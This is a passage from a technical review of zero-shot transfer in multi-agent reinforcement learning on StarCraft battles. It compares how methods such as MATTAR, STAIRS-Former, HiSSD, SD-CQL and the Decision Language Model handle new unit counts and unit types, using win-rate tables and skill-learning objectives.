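| MMM5 | 12 against 15 | 1.25 | 24 | 0 |
| MMM6 | 12 against 16 | 1.33 | 2 | 0 |

The ratio of enemy to allied units predicts win rates well in the MMM battles. MATTAR won 93 per cent of games on its training battle MMM4, 24 per cent with one more enemy marine (MMM5) and 2 per cent with two more (MMM6). It won every game on MMM0, which is MMM with two fewer marines on each side. The ratio predicts win rates less well for stalkers and zealots. MATTAR won only 14 per cent of games on 4s7z_vs_4s8z, although that task's ratio of 1.09 is within the training range of 1.00 to 1.125.

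A symmetric distance cannot distinguish adding an enemy from removing one. Removing an enemy from 8m_vs_9m gives 8m, and adding one to 10m_vs_11m gives 10m_vs_12m. Both changes have a distance of 1, but MATTAR won every game on 8m and only 8 per cent of games on 10m_vs_12m.

### What the mixture weights measure

MATTAR's weights could also measure closeness, based on how well the training vectors help to predict the new battle. Qin and colleagues report these weights for six held-out battles.

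| Held-out battle | Weights on the training battles |
|---|---|
| 4m | 5m 0.61, 8m_vs_9m 0.14, 5m_vs_6m 0.13, 10m_vs_11m 0.12 |
| 10m_vs_12m | 5m 0.43, 10m_vs_11m 0.43, 8m_vs_9m 0.08, 5m_vs_6m 0.07 |
| 3s4z | 3s5z 0.59, 2s3z 0.21, 3s5z_vs_3s6z 0.21 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s7z | 3s5z_vs_3s6z 0.61, 3s5z 0.21, 2s3z 0.18 |
| MMM0 | MMM 0.44, MMM4 0.40, MMM2 0.15 |
| MMM6 | MMM4 0.56, MMM 0.30, MMM2 0.14 |

The largest weight usually goes to the training battle that looks most similar. For 10m_vs_12m, however, 5m has as much weight as 10m_vs_11m. Qin and colleagues suggest that the ten marines split into groups, so that about five allies fight a similar number of enemies in each part of the battle. For MMM0, the second-largest weight is unexpectedly on MMM4, which differs from it by ten units in total, even though MMM2 differs by only six.

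The weights don't predict whether the policy will win. MMM6 has a weight of 0.56 on MMM4, but MATTAR won 2 per cent of games on MMM6. The weights also always add up to 1, even if no training battle is similar to the new one. A mixture cannot lie outside the range of the training vectors, which may be a problem for battles with a greater disadvantage than any in training. Qin and colleagues leave open whether a mixture can fully represent a new task.

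They replaced the vector with zeros to test whether it matters. The win rate on 3s4z fell from 99 to 20 per cent, but the policy still won every game on 6m, 7m, 8m and 10m. The policy clearly needs its vector in some battles, but zeros are an unfamiliar input, and using them also lowered the win rate on the training battle 2s3z from 100 to 15 per cent. A fairer comparison would give the policy the vector of the nearest training battle and skip the 50,000 steps of fitting.

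### Telling unfamiliar battles from hard ones

A transferred policy may lose a battle because the battle is unlike those it trained on, or because the battle is hard for any policy. Comparing the policy with a specialist trained on that battle helps to separate the two causes. If the specialist also loses, the battle may be hard for any policy. If the specialist usually wins, the transferred policy lacks something it could learn by training on that battle.

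On 10m_vs_12m, MATTAR won 8 per cent of games before any policy training on that battle. After Qin and colleagues trained the transferred policy on the battle for two million steps, it won about 86 per cent. The battle is therefore winnable, and most of the original failure was due to unfamiliarity. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps won about 40 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the battle is hard.

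The two comparisons differ because a specialist can fail to learn a winnable battle. This also happened on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where training on that battle alone gave a win rate of about 5 per cent, but training on it together with 2s3z and 3s5z gave about 60 per cent. A specialist's win rate is a lower limit on what is possible, so the best comparison is with the strongest known policy for the battle.

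MMM6 is probably both unfamiliar and hard. MATTAR won 2 per cent of games on it before further training and about 35 per cent after 800,000 more steps. A policy trained from scratch for 800,000 steps won none.

Qin and colleagues report no results on 4m_vs_5m from a specialist or from further training. According to the square law, winning it requires a larger advantage per marine than winning any other marine battle they tested, so it may be hard for every policy. MATTAR's 2 per cent win rate shows that raw counts predict win rates poorly, but it does not establish that 4m_vs_5m is unfamiliar.

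### Three offline task sets

Most recent offline studies use three sets of battles from *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data* (2023), which introduced the ODIS method.

| Task set | Training battles | Held-out battles |
|---|---|---|
| Marine-Easy | 3m, 5m, 10m | Within the range of training sizes: 4m, 6m, 7m, 8m, 9m. Above it: 11m, 12m |
| Marine-Hard | 3m, 5m_vs_6m, 9m_vs_10m | Even teams: 4m, 5m, 10m, 12m. Outnumbered by one: 7m_vs_8m, 8m_vs_9m, 10m_vs_11m. Outnumbered by two: 10m_vs_12m, 13m_vs_15m |
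| Stalker-Zealot | 2s3z, 2s4z, 3s5z | One stalker: 1s3z, 1s4z, 1s5z. Two: 2s5z. Three: 3s3z, 3s4z. Four: 4s3z, 4s4z, 4s5z, 4s6z |

QMIX policies produced the recordings, which come in four qualities. Expert recordings come from policies trained for two million steps, and medium recordings come from policies with roughly half the experts' win rate. Medium-expert recordings combine the two. Medium-replay recordings contain the games the medium policy played while learning. Training uses up to 2,000 games per battle.

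In the expert recordings of the training battles, the QMIX specialists won 99 per cent of games on 3m, 5m and 10m, 94 per cent on 9m_vs_10m, 72 per cent on 5m_vs_6m, and 95 or 96 per cent on each of the three stalker–zealot battles.

### STAIRS-Former

*STAIRS-Former* compares its network on these sets with UPDeT, ODIS and HiSSD, a later skill-based method. A problem with the attention in HiSSD, which uses a network like UPDeT's, motivated the work. In both the training battle 3m and the unseen 4m, each HiSSD agent spread its attention almost evenly over all the units and made little use of its memory.

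STAIRS-Former makes four main changes:

- It has two attention layers and applies the first one twice with the same weights, which gives it more steps to work out how units relate to each other.
- It keeps two memory vectors. One changes at every step, and the other changes every three steps to keep information for longer.
- After attention, it processes units and memories with separate layers.
- During training, it removes each other unit's vector with a probability of 10 per cent, so that the network practises with more unit counts than the recordings contain. This is called token dropout. It always keeps the agent's own vector, its memories and the target of the recorded action.

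The network learns by combining estimates of future reward with imitation of the recorded actions. Averaged over the three sets and four data qualities, it won 64.0 per cent of games on held-out battles, compared with 54.7 per cent for HiSSD. On training battles, it won 77.9 per cent and HiSSD won 64.8 per cent.

Removing token dropout lowered STAIRS-Former's win rate by about two percentage points on both training and held-out battles. In a simpler version without the new attention and memory designs, removing it lowered the held-out win rate more, from 58.7 to 53.2 per cent, but left the training win rate almost unchanged. Most of that loss came from Marine-Hard, where the held-out win rate fell from 54.1 to 40.1 per cent. This suggests that training with missing units helps with unfamiliar unit counts, at least in a simpler network.

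### Marine-Hard: easy extrapolation and failed interpolation

The next table gives the Marine-Hard results after training on expert recordings. The last column gives the win rate of a policy that did train on the battle, if one of these papers reports it. The QMIX figures come from the recordings. The UPDeT figures are Qin and colleagues' best-source results, presumably from policies trained on those battles.

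| Battle | STAIRS-Former | HiSSD | Policy trained on the battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (training) | 99 | 99 | 99 (QMIX) |
| 5m_vs_6m (training) | 71 | 73 | 72 (QMIX) |
| 9m_vs_10m (training) | 99 | 99 | 94 (QMIX) |
| 4m | 98 | 100 | Not reported |
| 5m | 100 | 100 | 99 (QMIX) |
| 10m | 100 | 99 | 99 (QMIX) |
| 12m | 99 | 79 | Not reported |
| 10m_vs_11m | 88 | 81 | 92 (UPDeT) |
| 8m_vs_9m | 36 | 49 | 84 (UPDeT) |
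| 7m_vs_8m | 25 | 43 | Not reported |
| 10m_vs_12m | 6 | 11 | About 86 (MATTAR, after further training) |
| 13m_vs_15m | 1 | 3 | Not reported |

Battles between equal numbers of units are easy for STAIRS-Former, including 12m, which is larger than any training battle. Surprisingly, it won only 25 per cent of games on 7m_vs_8m and 36 per cent on 8m_vs_9m, much less than on either of the outnumbered training battles, 5m_vs_6m and 9m_vs_10m. Both unseen battles lie between those two in the number of allies, the number of enemies, the ratio of allies to enemies, and the number of enemies that the square law predicts will survive.

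These battles are winnable. UPDeT won 84 per cent of games on 8m_vs_9m, and MATTAR won 83 per cent on 7m_vs_8m without training its policy on that task. Training on 8m_vs_9m may have helped MATTAR, which also learned by playing and possibly used a different version of the game. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that 7m_vs_8m is mainly unfamiliar to STAIRS-Former rather than hard.

Two battles at the same distance from training can also have very different results. Both 8m_vs_9m and 10m_vs_11m differ from 9m_vs_10m by one marine on each side, but STAIRS-Former won 36 per cent of games on the first and 88 per cent on the second, possibly because one extra enemy is a larger disadvantage for a smaller team. By the square law, the allied marines must be 1.27 times as effective as the enemies to make the fight even in 8m_vs_9m, 1.23 times in 9m_vs_10m and 1.21 times in 10m_vs_11m. However,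 SD-CQL did better with the smaller team, winning 72 per cent on 8m_vs_9m and 60 per cent on 10m_vs_11m.

None of these papers gives a specialist result for 13m_vs_15m. The low scores there could mean that the battle is hard, unfamiliar or both.

### When the set further away gives better results

On Marine-Easy with expert recordings, STAIRS-Former won at least 97 per cent of games in every battle, which is too high throughout to tell whether some held-out sizes were closer to the training tasks than others. With medium recordings, it won 93 to 98 per cent on 7m, 8m and 9m, which lie between the training sizes of 5 and 10, and 94 per cent on 10m itself. It won only 66 per cent on 11m and 12m, although 11m has just one more marine on each side than 10m.

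Distance from the training sizes doesn't fully explain this drop. The battle 12m is in both the Marine-Easy and Marine-Hard test sets, which allows a direct comparison of the two training sets. Its nearest training battle is 10m in Marine-Easy, at a distance of 2.8, and 9m_vs_10m in Marine-Hard, at a distance of 3.6. The table gives win rates on 12m from *STAIRS-Former* and from Wang and colleagues.

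| Method | Expert, Marine-Easy | Expert, Marine-Hard | Medium, Marine-Easy | Medium, Marine-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS-Former | 98 | 99 | 66 | 96 |
| HiSSD | 96 | 79 | 41 | 88 |
| ODIS | 69 | 16 | 31 | 56 |
| SD-CQL | 93 | 69 | 35 | 78 |
| BC-t | 100 | 69 | 38 | 75 |

With expert recordings, every method except STAIRS-Former did much better after training on the nearer set. With medium recordings, all five methods did much better after training on the farther set.

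The quality of play in the recordings probably explains this. The medium policy on 10m won 54 per cent of even fights. The medium policy on 9m_vs_10m won 41 per cent while outnumbered, which probably takes more skill. After training on medium recordings, HiSSD won 96 per cent of games on 10m using the Marine-Hard set, which has no recordings of 10m, but only 66 per cent using the Marine-Easy set, which includes them.

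### Low win rates without a transfer gap

*STAIRS-Former* also tests new team sizes in SMACv2. It trains on equal teams of 3, 5 and 10 units, then tests on teams of 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its average win rate is 31.0 per cent on the training sizes and 30.0 per cent on the new ones. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the low score on new sizes doesn't suggest poor transfer. The medium policies that produced some of the recordings won only 40 to 44 per cent of games, so the low scores probably reflect random battles that are hard to learn and recordings of mediocre play.

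Comparing average win rates on training and held-out battles is less useful for Marine-Hard. Averaged across all data qualities, STAIRS-Former won 79 per cent of its training battles and 57 per cent of the held-out ones. But the held-out set ranges from very easy battles, such as 5m, to ones as difficult as 10m_vs_12m, so the 22-point difference reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

A policy can also fall short of a specialist on a battle it trained on. After training on expert stalker–zealot recordings, STAIRS-Former won 78 per cent of games on the training battle 2s4z, compared with 95 per cent for the QMIX expert. It also won 78 per cent on the unseen 1s3z. Even if a specialist could win nearly every game on 1s3z, unfamiliarity would not necessarily explain the gap, because there is a similar gap on 2s4z.

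The stalker–zealot battles all have equal teams, so the balance of forces cannot explain the differences between them. Unit counts are also an unreliable guide. Both 3s4z and 4s5z differ from a training battle by one unit on each side, but STAIRS-Former won 93 per cent of games on the first and 53 per cent on the second. Win rates follow the number of stalkers more closely. Teams in the training battles have two or three stalkers, and held-out battles with two or three per team had an average win rate of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for one stalker and 60 per cent for four.

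## New unit types and new mixtures of units

The offline stalker–zealot sets test new mixtures of familiar unit types. A battle with a unit type that never appeared in training is a different test, because the policy could not have learned how that unit moves or fights.

Mahajan and colleagues, whose capability distance ignores the enemy team, tested both new unit types and new mixtures in a simple predator–prey game. Four predators hunt prey on a grid and catch one only if their combined strength at least equals its health. In the mixture test, agents trained in teams with strengths (2, 3, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 1, 2), then played in new teams such as (1, 1, 1, 3). In the unit-type test, the training strengths ranged from 1 to 3, and every new team had a predator of strength 4.

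Agents that could observe their teammates' strengths did better in new mixtures than agents that could not. But when a teammate had the unfamiliar strength of 4, agents with this information did slightly worse than those without it. Mahajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had not properly learned what the strength values meant.

### Ten-unit StarCraft teams

Mahajan and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in StarCraft, with ten units on each side and three unit types per race. In the easy version, agents trained on teams with one, two or all three types and were tested on other formations. In the hard version, every training team had exactly two types, and most test teams had all three.

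Mahajan and colleagues always made the enemy team a copy of the allied team so that a good policy could win nearly every game. This keeps the forces even, but each new formation changes both armies. The units could see the whole map, so hidden enemies did not cause any losses.

Every unit type appeared in training in both versions, so even the hard version tests new mixtures of units, not new types. We measured how new each mixture was by the smallest number of unit swaps needed to turn the test team into a training team.

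| Version | Training teams | Test teams | One swap | Two swaps | Three swaps | Four swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, easy | 22 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protoss, easy | 27 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zerg, easy | 27 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Terran, hard | 17 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Protoss, hard | 21 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Zerg, hard | 21 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

All the easy test teams are one swap from a training team, and so are 18 of the 41 hard ones. For example, eight marines, one marauder and one medivac become a training team if a marine replaces the medivac. The furthest test teams have a single unit type. Ten colossi and ten banelings are each four swaps away, because no training team had more than six of either. An average over the hard test teams therefore combines teams that are barely new with teams that are very different from those in training.

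Mahajan and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values. Win rates were low on the hard versions, and changing the formations made StarCraft much harder even for teams that the agents had trained with. The performance gap between training and test formations was often small, but that isn't evidence of good transfer when the policy also loses in training. These 2022 experiments show that the algorithms struggled to learn many formations at once, but they are less useful for judging how far a new mixture is from a familiar one.

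### Telling agents their teammates' types

Each agent always observed its own type. In half of the runs, it also observed its teammates' types, with one slot per type. This extra information made little difference in the ten-unit battles, especially in the hard versions.

The same kind of information was more useful when units differed by degree. In other experiments, Mahajan and colleagues lowered the accuracy or health of the allied units by a total equivalent to losing one unit. For example, three marines could have accuracies of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Agents that knew these values did better on new combinations. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that such values are easier to use because they are directly relevant to an agent's next action. They also suggest that focus fire remains just as useful when accuracy is lower.

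A policy may also be able to interpolate between continuous values. Training with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.75 gives it some basis for handling 0.6, but there is nothing between the slot for a marine and the slot for a medivac. This is a reason to describe units by their attributes. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a battle simulator in which agents observe the specifications of every visible unit, so a new unit can be a new combination of familiar attributes. The new unit may still need a new tactic, as a healer would in a team that had previously had only fighters.

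### Leaving out a whole race

Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested new unit types directly in *MARL-GPT*. They trained a transformer on recordings of expert play in SMACv2, with five allies against five or six enemies. One version learned from all three races. A second had no Terran recordings, so its training data contained no marines, marauders or medivacs. A third learned from all three races but without the part of the training loss that rewards copying the recorded actions. The table gives win rates in per cent, and an asterisk marks battles that were not in training.

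| Battle | All races | No Terran data | All races, no copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| terran_5_vs_5 | 88 | 44* | 80 |
| terran_5_vs_6 | 52 | 16* | 41 |
| terran_7_vs_7 | 16* | 2* | 60* |
| terran_10_vs_10 | 0* | 0* | 47* |
| protoss_10_vs_10 | 0* | 0* | 8* |
| zerg_10_vs_10 | 1* | 0* | 28* |

Without any Terran data, the policy won half as many five-a-side Terran games as the policy that had trained on them. The policy trained with Terran units won only 16 per cent of games with seven a side, so adding two units to each team reduced the win rate more than leaving out the Terran data did. For this network, three new unit types at a familiar team size were closer to the training tasks than familiar types in a larger team.

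Part of the explanation may be that the new unit types did not use new inputs. Bae and colleagues list 82 numbers in an agent's observation on terran_5_vs_5. Nine type slots for each of the other nine units would take up 81 of them, leaving no room for those units' positions and health. Three slots per unit would fit, but the races must then share them. If Nesterova and colleagues kept this layout, a marine was encoded in a slot that had already represented a Protoss or Zerg unit. The policy would have misidentified the marine, but it would have had trained weights for that slot.

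Healing also matters less than one might expect from the list of unit types, because 59 per cent of five-unit Terran teams have no medivac. A policy that never learned to heal could still win 44 per cent of its games if it could shoot and focus fire with its other units.

### The Decision Language Model

Another way to avoid untrained slots is to write each observation as text. Zhang and colleagues do this in the Decision Language Model (DLM), which starts from a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on ordinary text. A short instruction names the map. A message then lists the agent's own ID number, type, health and shield, followed by similar details and the relative position of each visible ally and enemy. The model outputs an action in words, such as an order to attack enemy 2.

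Converting an observation to text does not add information that the observation lacks. In Zhang and colleagues' example from 2s_vs_1sc, the type field contains only a dash because each team has a single unit type. On 3s_vs_3z, the map name is therefore the only part of the prompt that identifies the enemies as zealots. The name works as a task label, and a language model might benefit from its resemblance to the name of a training map, 3s_vs_5z. Zhang and colleagues did not test DLM without map names, so we can't tell how much of its transfer depends on them.

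DLM learns in two stages from games recorded on 15 SMAC maps. On each map, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy until it won more than 80 per cent of games, then recorded 4,000 of its games.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from half of the games to predict each recorded action from the text before it. The training text places teammates' histories one after another, so the model can learn how one agent's actions relate to what the others saw and did. In tests, each agent has only its own history.

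The second stage uses the other half of the games, but only the moments where the first-stage model chose an impossible action or disagreed with the recording. The model proposes four actions for each moment, and the software scores them:

- An impossible action scores −1.
- A possible action that differs from the recording scores 0.
- The recorded action scores between −1 and 1, depending on how much reward the team earned afterwards.

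Training then makes actions that scored above the group's average more likely, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Because the recorded action can have a negative score, the model can learn to avoid choices that led to poor results.

Using all the games for the first stage did not work as well as using some of them for a second stage. On MMM2, a training map, doubling the first-stage data raised the win rate from 90.8 to 91.7 per cent, while adding the second stage raised it to 97.3 per cent.

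### Which test units are new

The training maps cover more unit types than the held-out scores might suggest:

- Marines only: 5m_vs_6m, 8m_vs_9m, 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m
- Marines, marauders and medivacs: MMM2
- Stalkers and zealots: 2s3z, 3s5z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 3s_vs_5z
- Colossi, with or against other types: 1c3s5z and 2c_vs_64zg
- Zerglings, banelings or hydralisks: bane_vs_bane, corridor and 6h_vs_8z
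- Stalkers against a spine crawler: 2s_vs_1sc

Together the training maps contain all nine unit types that SMACv2 uses. Only two of the eleven held-out tasks add new ones, although Zhang and colleagues write that the held-out tasks "introduce novel unit types". In 1o_10b_vs_1r, an overseer and ten banelings hunt a roach. In 1o_2r_vs_4r, an overseer and two roaches fight four reapers. (The paper prints a zero instead of the letter o in both names.) The new types are the overseer, a flying scout that cannot attack; the roach, a sturdy Zerg fighter; and the reaper, a fast Terran infantry unit.

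A unit type seen in training can also appear in a new role. Hydralisks are only allies in training, on 6h_vs_8z, so DLM's units first face them as enemies in the SMACv2 Zerg battles.

The table gives every zero-shot win rate as a percentage. For fixed battles between familiar unit types, it also gives the straight-line distance to the nearest training map with the same types. We calculated this distance from unscaled unit counts. Gato is a general-purpose transformer that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and trained on their own recordings.

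| Held-out battle | Nearest map | Distance | MADT | Gato | DLM, first stage | DLM, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 3s_vs_5z | 2.0 | 45 | 52 | 71 | 78 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 3s_vs_5z | 1.0 | 73 | 67 | 79 | 82 |
| 3m | 5m_vs_6m | 3.6 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 93 |
| 8m | 8m_vs_9m | 1.0 | 69 | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| 25m | 27m_vs_30m | 5.4 | 57 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| MMM | MMM2 | 2.0 | 85 | 68 | 99 | 100 |
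| 1o_10b_vs_1r | New types | – | 13 | 7 | 57 | 64 |
| 1o_2r_vs_4r | New types | – | 11 | 2 | 64 | 69 |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | Random teams | – | 0 | 0 | 59 | 67 |
| terran_5_vs_5 | Random teams | – | 0 | 0 | 64 | 79 |
| zerg_5_vs_5 | Random teams | – | 0 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

### Do closer tasks have higher win rates?

Zhang and colleagues claim that closer tasks transfer better, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives a measure of closeness. The appendix has a two-dimensional plot of observations from the training maps, but it includes no held-out battles, so it cannot show which of them are close.

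Across the six fixed battles with familiar unit types, the results do not show that transfer is easier when unit counts are closer to those in training. The correlation between distance in unit counts and DLM's win rate is +0.33, though six battles give only a rough estimate. DLM wins 99 per cent of the time in 25m, the furthest battle.

All six maps also have fewer enemies per ally than their nearest training map. MMM has the same allied units as MMM2 but two fewer enemies, and 25m has equal sides, while the enemy in 27m_vs_30m has three extra marines. High scores on these maps may therefore reflect easier battles as much as similarity to the training maps.

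The stalkers provide the best evidence for the claim. DLM won 94 per cent of games on its training map, 3s_vs_5z, but only 82 per cent against four zealots and 78 per cent against three. Difficulty cannot explain the decline, because fewer zealots are easier to beat. The policy may have learned a kiting pattern that depends on being chased by five zealots. The drop from 82 to 78 per cent could be noise, though.

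The number of new unit types also does not predict DLM's win rate by itself. DLM won 69 per cent of games on 1o_2r_vs_4r, where every unit is of a new type. It did worse on 1o_10b_vs_1r, where ten of the eleven allies are familiar banelings, and on the SMACv2 Protoss and Zerg battles, where all the types are familiar. However, these battles differ in too many other ways to show that new types are harmless.

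For the SMACv2 battles, we can compare DLM with specialists that Nesterova and colleagues trained on a billion observations per task. These specialists are stronger than those in the earlier SMACv2 table.

| Battle | DLM, zero-shot | Specialist | Difference | Games with the same armies as a DLM training map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terran_5_vs_5 | 79 | 91 | 12 | None |
| protoss_5_vs_5 | 67 | 87 | 20 | 18% |
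| zerg_5_vs_5 | 58 | 72 | 14 | None |

DLM scores 12 to 20 points below the specialists, so some of its losses come from unfamiliarity rather than from unwinnable battles. But the three races rank in the same order for DLM and the specialists, which suggests that difficulty explains much of the difference between races.

The last column supports the same point. A Protoss team of five has two stalkers and three zealots with probability 10 × 0.45⁵, or 18 per cent, and SMACv2 gives the enemy the same units. Those games have the same armies as the training map 2s3z, though the units start in different places. No Terran or Zerg game has the same armies as a training map. By army composition, Protoss should be the closest of the three to the training tasks, yet DLM did better with Terran and had its largest shortfall with Protoss.

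### Why MADT and Gato won no SMACv2 games

MADT and Gato won no games on the three SMACv2 maps, although they won some on every other held-out map. Unfamiliar armies don't seem to be the cause. If they were, we would expect both models to do at least as badly with overseers and roaches, but MADT won 11 and 13 per cent of those games.

DLM was trained on the same recorded games and won 42 to 64 per cent of games after its first stage. The recordings therefore contain behaviour that works in SMACv2, at least for a model that is pretrained on ordinary text and can process the new observations.

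An incompatible input format is a likely cause of the zeros. MADT, introduced in *Offline Pre-trained Multi-Agent Decision Transformer* (Meng, Wen and colleagues, 2021), pads the end of each observation with zeros, so the meaning of each position depends on the map. In 2s3z, each enemy is described by eight numbers, and the last three give its shield and type. The observation length that Bae and colleagues report for terran_5_vs_5 also fits eight numbers per enemy, but Terran units have no shields, so the last three must all give the type. A network trained on 2s3z could therefore treat one of the Terran types as a full shield.

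The total length of the observation also differs. SMAC's usual layout would give 80 numbers for this battle, while SMACv2 gives 82, probably because it adds the agent's own coordinates. The 11 actions are the same as in 2s3z, so they are unlikely to be the problem.

A new layout does not always lead to failure. Moving from 8m_vs_9m to 8m removes one enemy and shifts all the teammates' numbers by five places, but MADT still won 69 per cent of games on 8m. A win rate of zero can also have a cause other than the format. In Nesterova and colleagues' experiment, removing the copying loss raised the win rate on terran_10_vs_10 from 0 to 47 per cent with no change in format.

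A researcher could separate the causes by reproducing the armies, starting positions and attack ranges of 2s3z in SMACv2 while keeping SMACv2's observation format. If MADT won on 2s3z in SMAC but lost every game in this copy, the observation format would be the cause. Until someone runs such a test, the zero win rates are weak evidence that SMACv2 battles are far from the training maps.

### Working out the task from retrieved experience

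A team that meets the same new mixture repeatedly could learn about it without changing the policy's weights. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, give a transformer examples of earlier games along with the current one. Their method, MAICC, works in four steps:

1. Train a network to turn recorded play into vectors, so that similar games have similar vectors. It learns by predicting the agents' actions, the rewards and the next observations.
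2. During a test game, compare each agent's play so far with the games in memory.
3. Retrieve two games that are similar and had good results, and add them to the policy's input.
4. Store the finished game in memory and play again, for up to 100 games.

At first, the memory consists almost entirely of recordings from the training tasks. As the team plays, its own games on the new task gradually replace these recordings, and the probability of drawing on them falls to 10 per cent after 50 games and 1 per cent after 100.

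Jiang and colleagues tested this on SMACv2 tasks that varied in race, team size, unit mixture and starting positions. The training tasks included all nine unit types, so the experiment tested new mixtures. The table gives the average return in the final game, where a win is worth about 20.

| Games in memory | Return |
|---|---|
| Training recordings only | 11.17 |
| New task only | 12.16 |
| Training recordings, then increasingly the new task | 14.51 |

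The score of 14.51 is not zero-shot because the team uses data from the held-out task and carries it from one game to the next, which the definition forbids even though the weights stay fixed. The version with only training recordings does count as zero-shot. The difference of 3.3 points therefore measures what experience of the new task adds. This difference is in return, so it does not translate directly into a win rate.

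Jiang and colleagues also trained MADT on their recordings. On unseen SMAC and SMACv2 tasks, it did about as well as two retrieval or memory methods designed for single agents. MADT can evidently play SMACv2 after training on it, but that training made both the format and the battles familiar, so this result does not show whether the format or the battles caused the earlier zeros.

MAICC's retrieval step measures closeness from play instead of unit lists. When the vectors it compares also included the reward still to come, the return fell from 14.51 to 13.52, probably because games from unrelated tasks can look alike if their scores are similar. Under the same retrieval rule, vectors trained to predict only the agents' actions gave a return of 10.55, compared with 13.61 for vectors trained to predict rewards and observations as well. Retrieved games were more useful when they matched the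 current game in how the battle responded to the agents as well as in what the agents did.

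## Shared tactics as a measure of closeness

Unit counts and types describe the armies but not the tactics a policy needs to win. Another view is that two battles are close if the same tactics win both, whatever their sizes. All battles between equal numbers of marines would then be close to each other, because focus fire and well-timed retreats win them all. The task 3s_vs_5z would be far from them, because its stalkers have to kite.

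Several methods for offline multi-task learning build on this idea. They call a reusable pattern of behaviour a skill, and the argument that skills make transfer possible has three premises:

1. A battle breaks down into skills that recur in other battles.
2. Agents can learn these skills from recordings of a few battles.
3. The new battle needs no skill that is missing from those recordings.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a policy with all the right skills can still use them at the wrong moment. The conclusion also requires that the policy's way of choosing between skills works in the new battle.

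### ODIS: a fixed set of skills

DT2GS (2023), an early version of the idea, splits a battle into subtasks that can recur in other battles. Wang and colleagues group it with methods that learn mainly through live play. ODIS, from *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data*, instead extracts skills from recorded play.

ODIS trains in two stages. In the first, an encoder receives the full state and the team's actions, and assigns each agent one of a fixed number of skills. A decoder then tries to reproduce the agent's action from that skill and the agent's own history. *Latent Skill Discovery* (2024), a set of notes on the method, gives the quantity that training maximises. For each agent i, it is the average of:

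log p(aᵢ | τᵢ, zᵢ) − β × D_KL(q(zᵢ | s, a) ‖ uniform)

Here zᵢ is the agent's skill, aᵢ its recorded action, τᵢ its history, s the state and a the whole team's actions. The encoder is q and the decoder is p. The first term is higher when the skill helps the decoder predict the action. The second penalises the encoder for departing from equal probabilities across skills. With four skills, the penalty before multiplying by β is 0 if each has a probability of 1/4, and log 4 (about 1.39) if the encoder is certain of one. If β is too high, the skills carry no information.

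In the second stage, ODIS learns the value of each skill with an offline method related to QMIX. At test time, each agent chooses a skill using only its own history, and the decoder turns the skill into an action. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can choose the best skill and still take a poor action, because one skill can cover several actions and the decoder picks among them by imitation.

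### HiSSD: common and task-specific skills

Liu and colleagues argue that a policy also needs to know what is particular to each battle. Their method, HiSSD, gives every agent two skill vectors and trains them in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into a common skill, c. A second network uses the common skills of all the agents to predict the next full state, s′.
2. A value network estimates future reward, which lets training give more weight to moments that turned out well.
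3. Another encoder produces a task-specific skill. It learns to give similar vectors to two agents in the same battle and different vectors to agents in different battles.
4. A decoder learns to reproduce the recorded action from the observation and both skills.

The common skills learn by maximising the average of:

exp((r + γV′ − V) / α) × log f(s′ | c)

V and V′ are the estimated values before and after the step, r is the reward, and f is the probability that the network assigns to the state that followed. Liu and colleagues set α to 10, so a step that went 5 points better than expected has a weight of 1.65, and one that went 5 points worse has a weight of 0.61.

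The task-specific skill is difficult to use in zero-shot tests because its encoder learned to tell the training battles apart, and nothing in training determines where it should place a new one. Liu and colleagues plotted these skills for five marine battles and found separate groups for 3m, 4m and 5m, but overlapping ones for 10m and 12m. They interpret the overlap as a failure to detect the difference between the two large battles, but it could also mean that both require the same tactics.

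### SD-CQL: skills that predict the next observation

Wang and colleagues' SD-CQL finds skills without using the full state or a fixed number of skills. It turns each agent's observation into a skill vector of 32 numbers, then uses that vector and partly hidden information about the other units to predict the agent's next observation. Because the network doesn't receive the action the agent is about to take, it can predict well only if the skill vector captures what agents in that situation tend to do next.

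The policy then learns the value of each action, given the skill. The total loss is:

L = (1 − η)(L_TD + αL_CQL) + ηL_BC + L_Rec

- L_TD is the usual error in the estimate of future reward.
- L_CQL lowers the values of randomly chosen actions relative to recorded ones, so that the policy doesn't overrate actions it has no evidence about.
- L_BC penalises departures from the recorded actions.
- L_Rec is the average squared error in predicting the next observation.

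The weight η sets the balance between imitation and value learning. Wang and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the task set and the quality of the recordings.

SD-CQL can choose a better action within a skill, whereas ODIS learns to act within a skill by imitation. The two methods also find skills differently, so it is harder to tell which change explains a difference in their results.

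### Held-out win rates by data quality

The table gives win rates averaged over the individual held-out battles. It covers the three offline task sets from the earlier section on unit counts. The SD-CQL paper's imitation column shows BC-t, and the HiSSD paper's shows the better of BC-t and a variant that also receives a target return.

| Task set and recordings | Imitation, SD-CQL paper | ODIS, SD-CQL paper | SD-CQL | Imitation, HiSSD paper | ODIS, HiSSD paper | HiSSD |
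|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine-Easy, expert | 98 | 64 | 96 | 78 | 82 | 99 |
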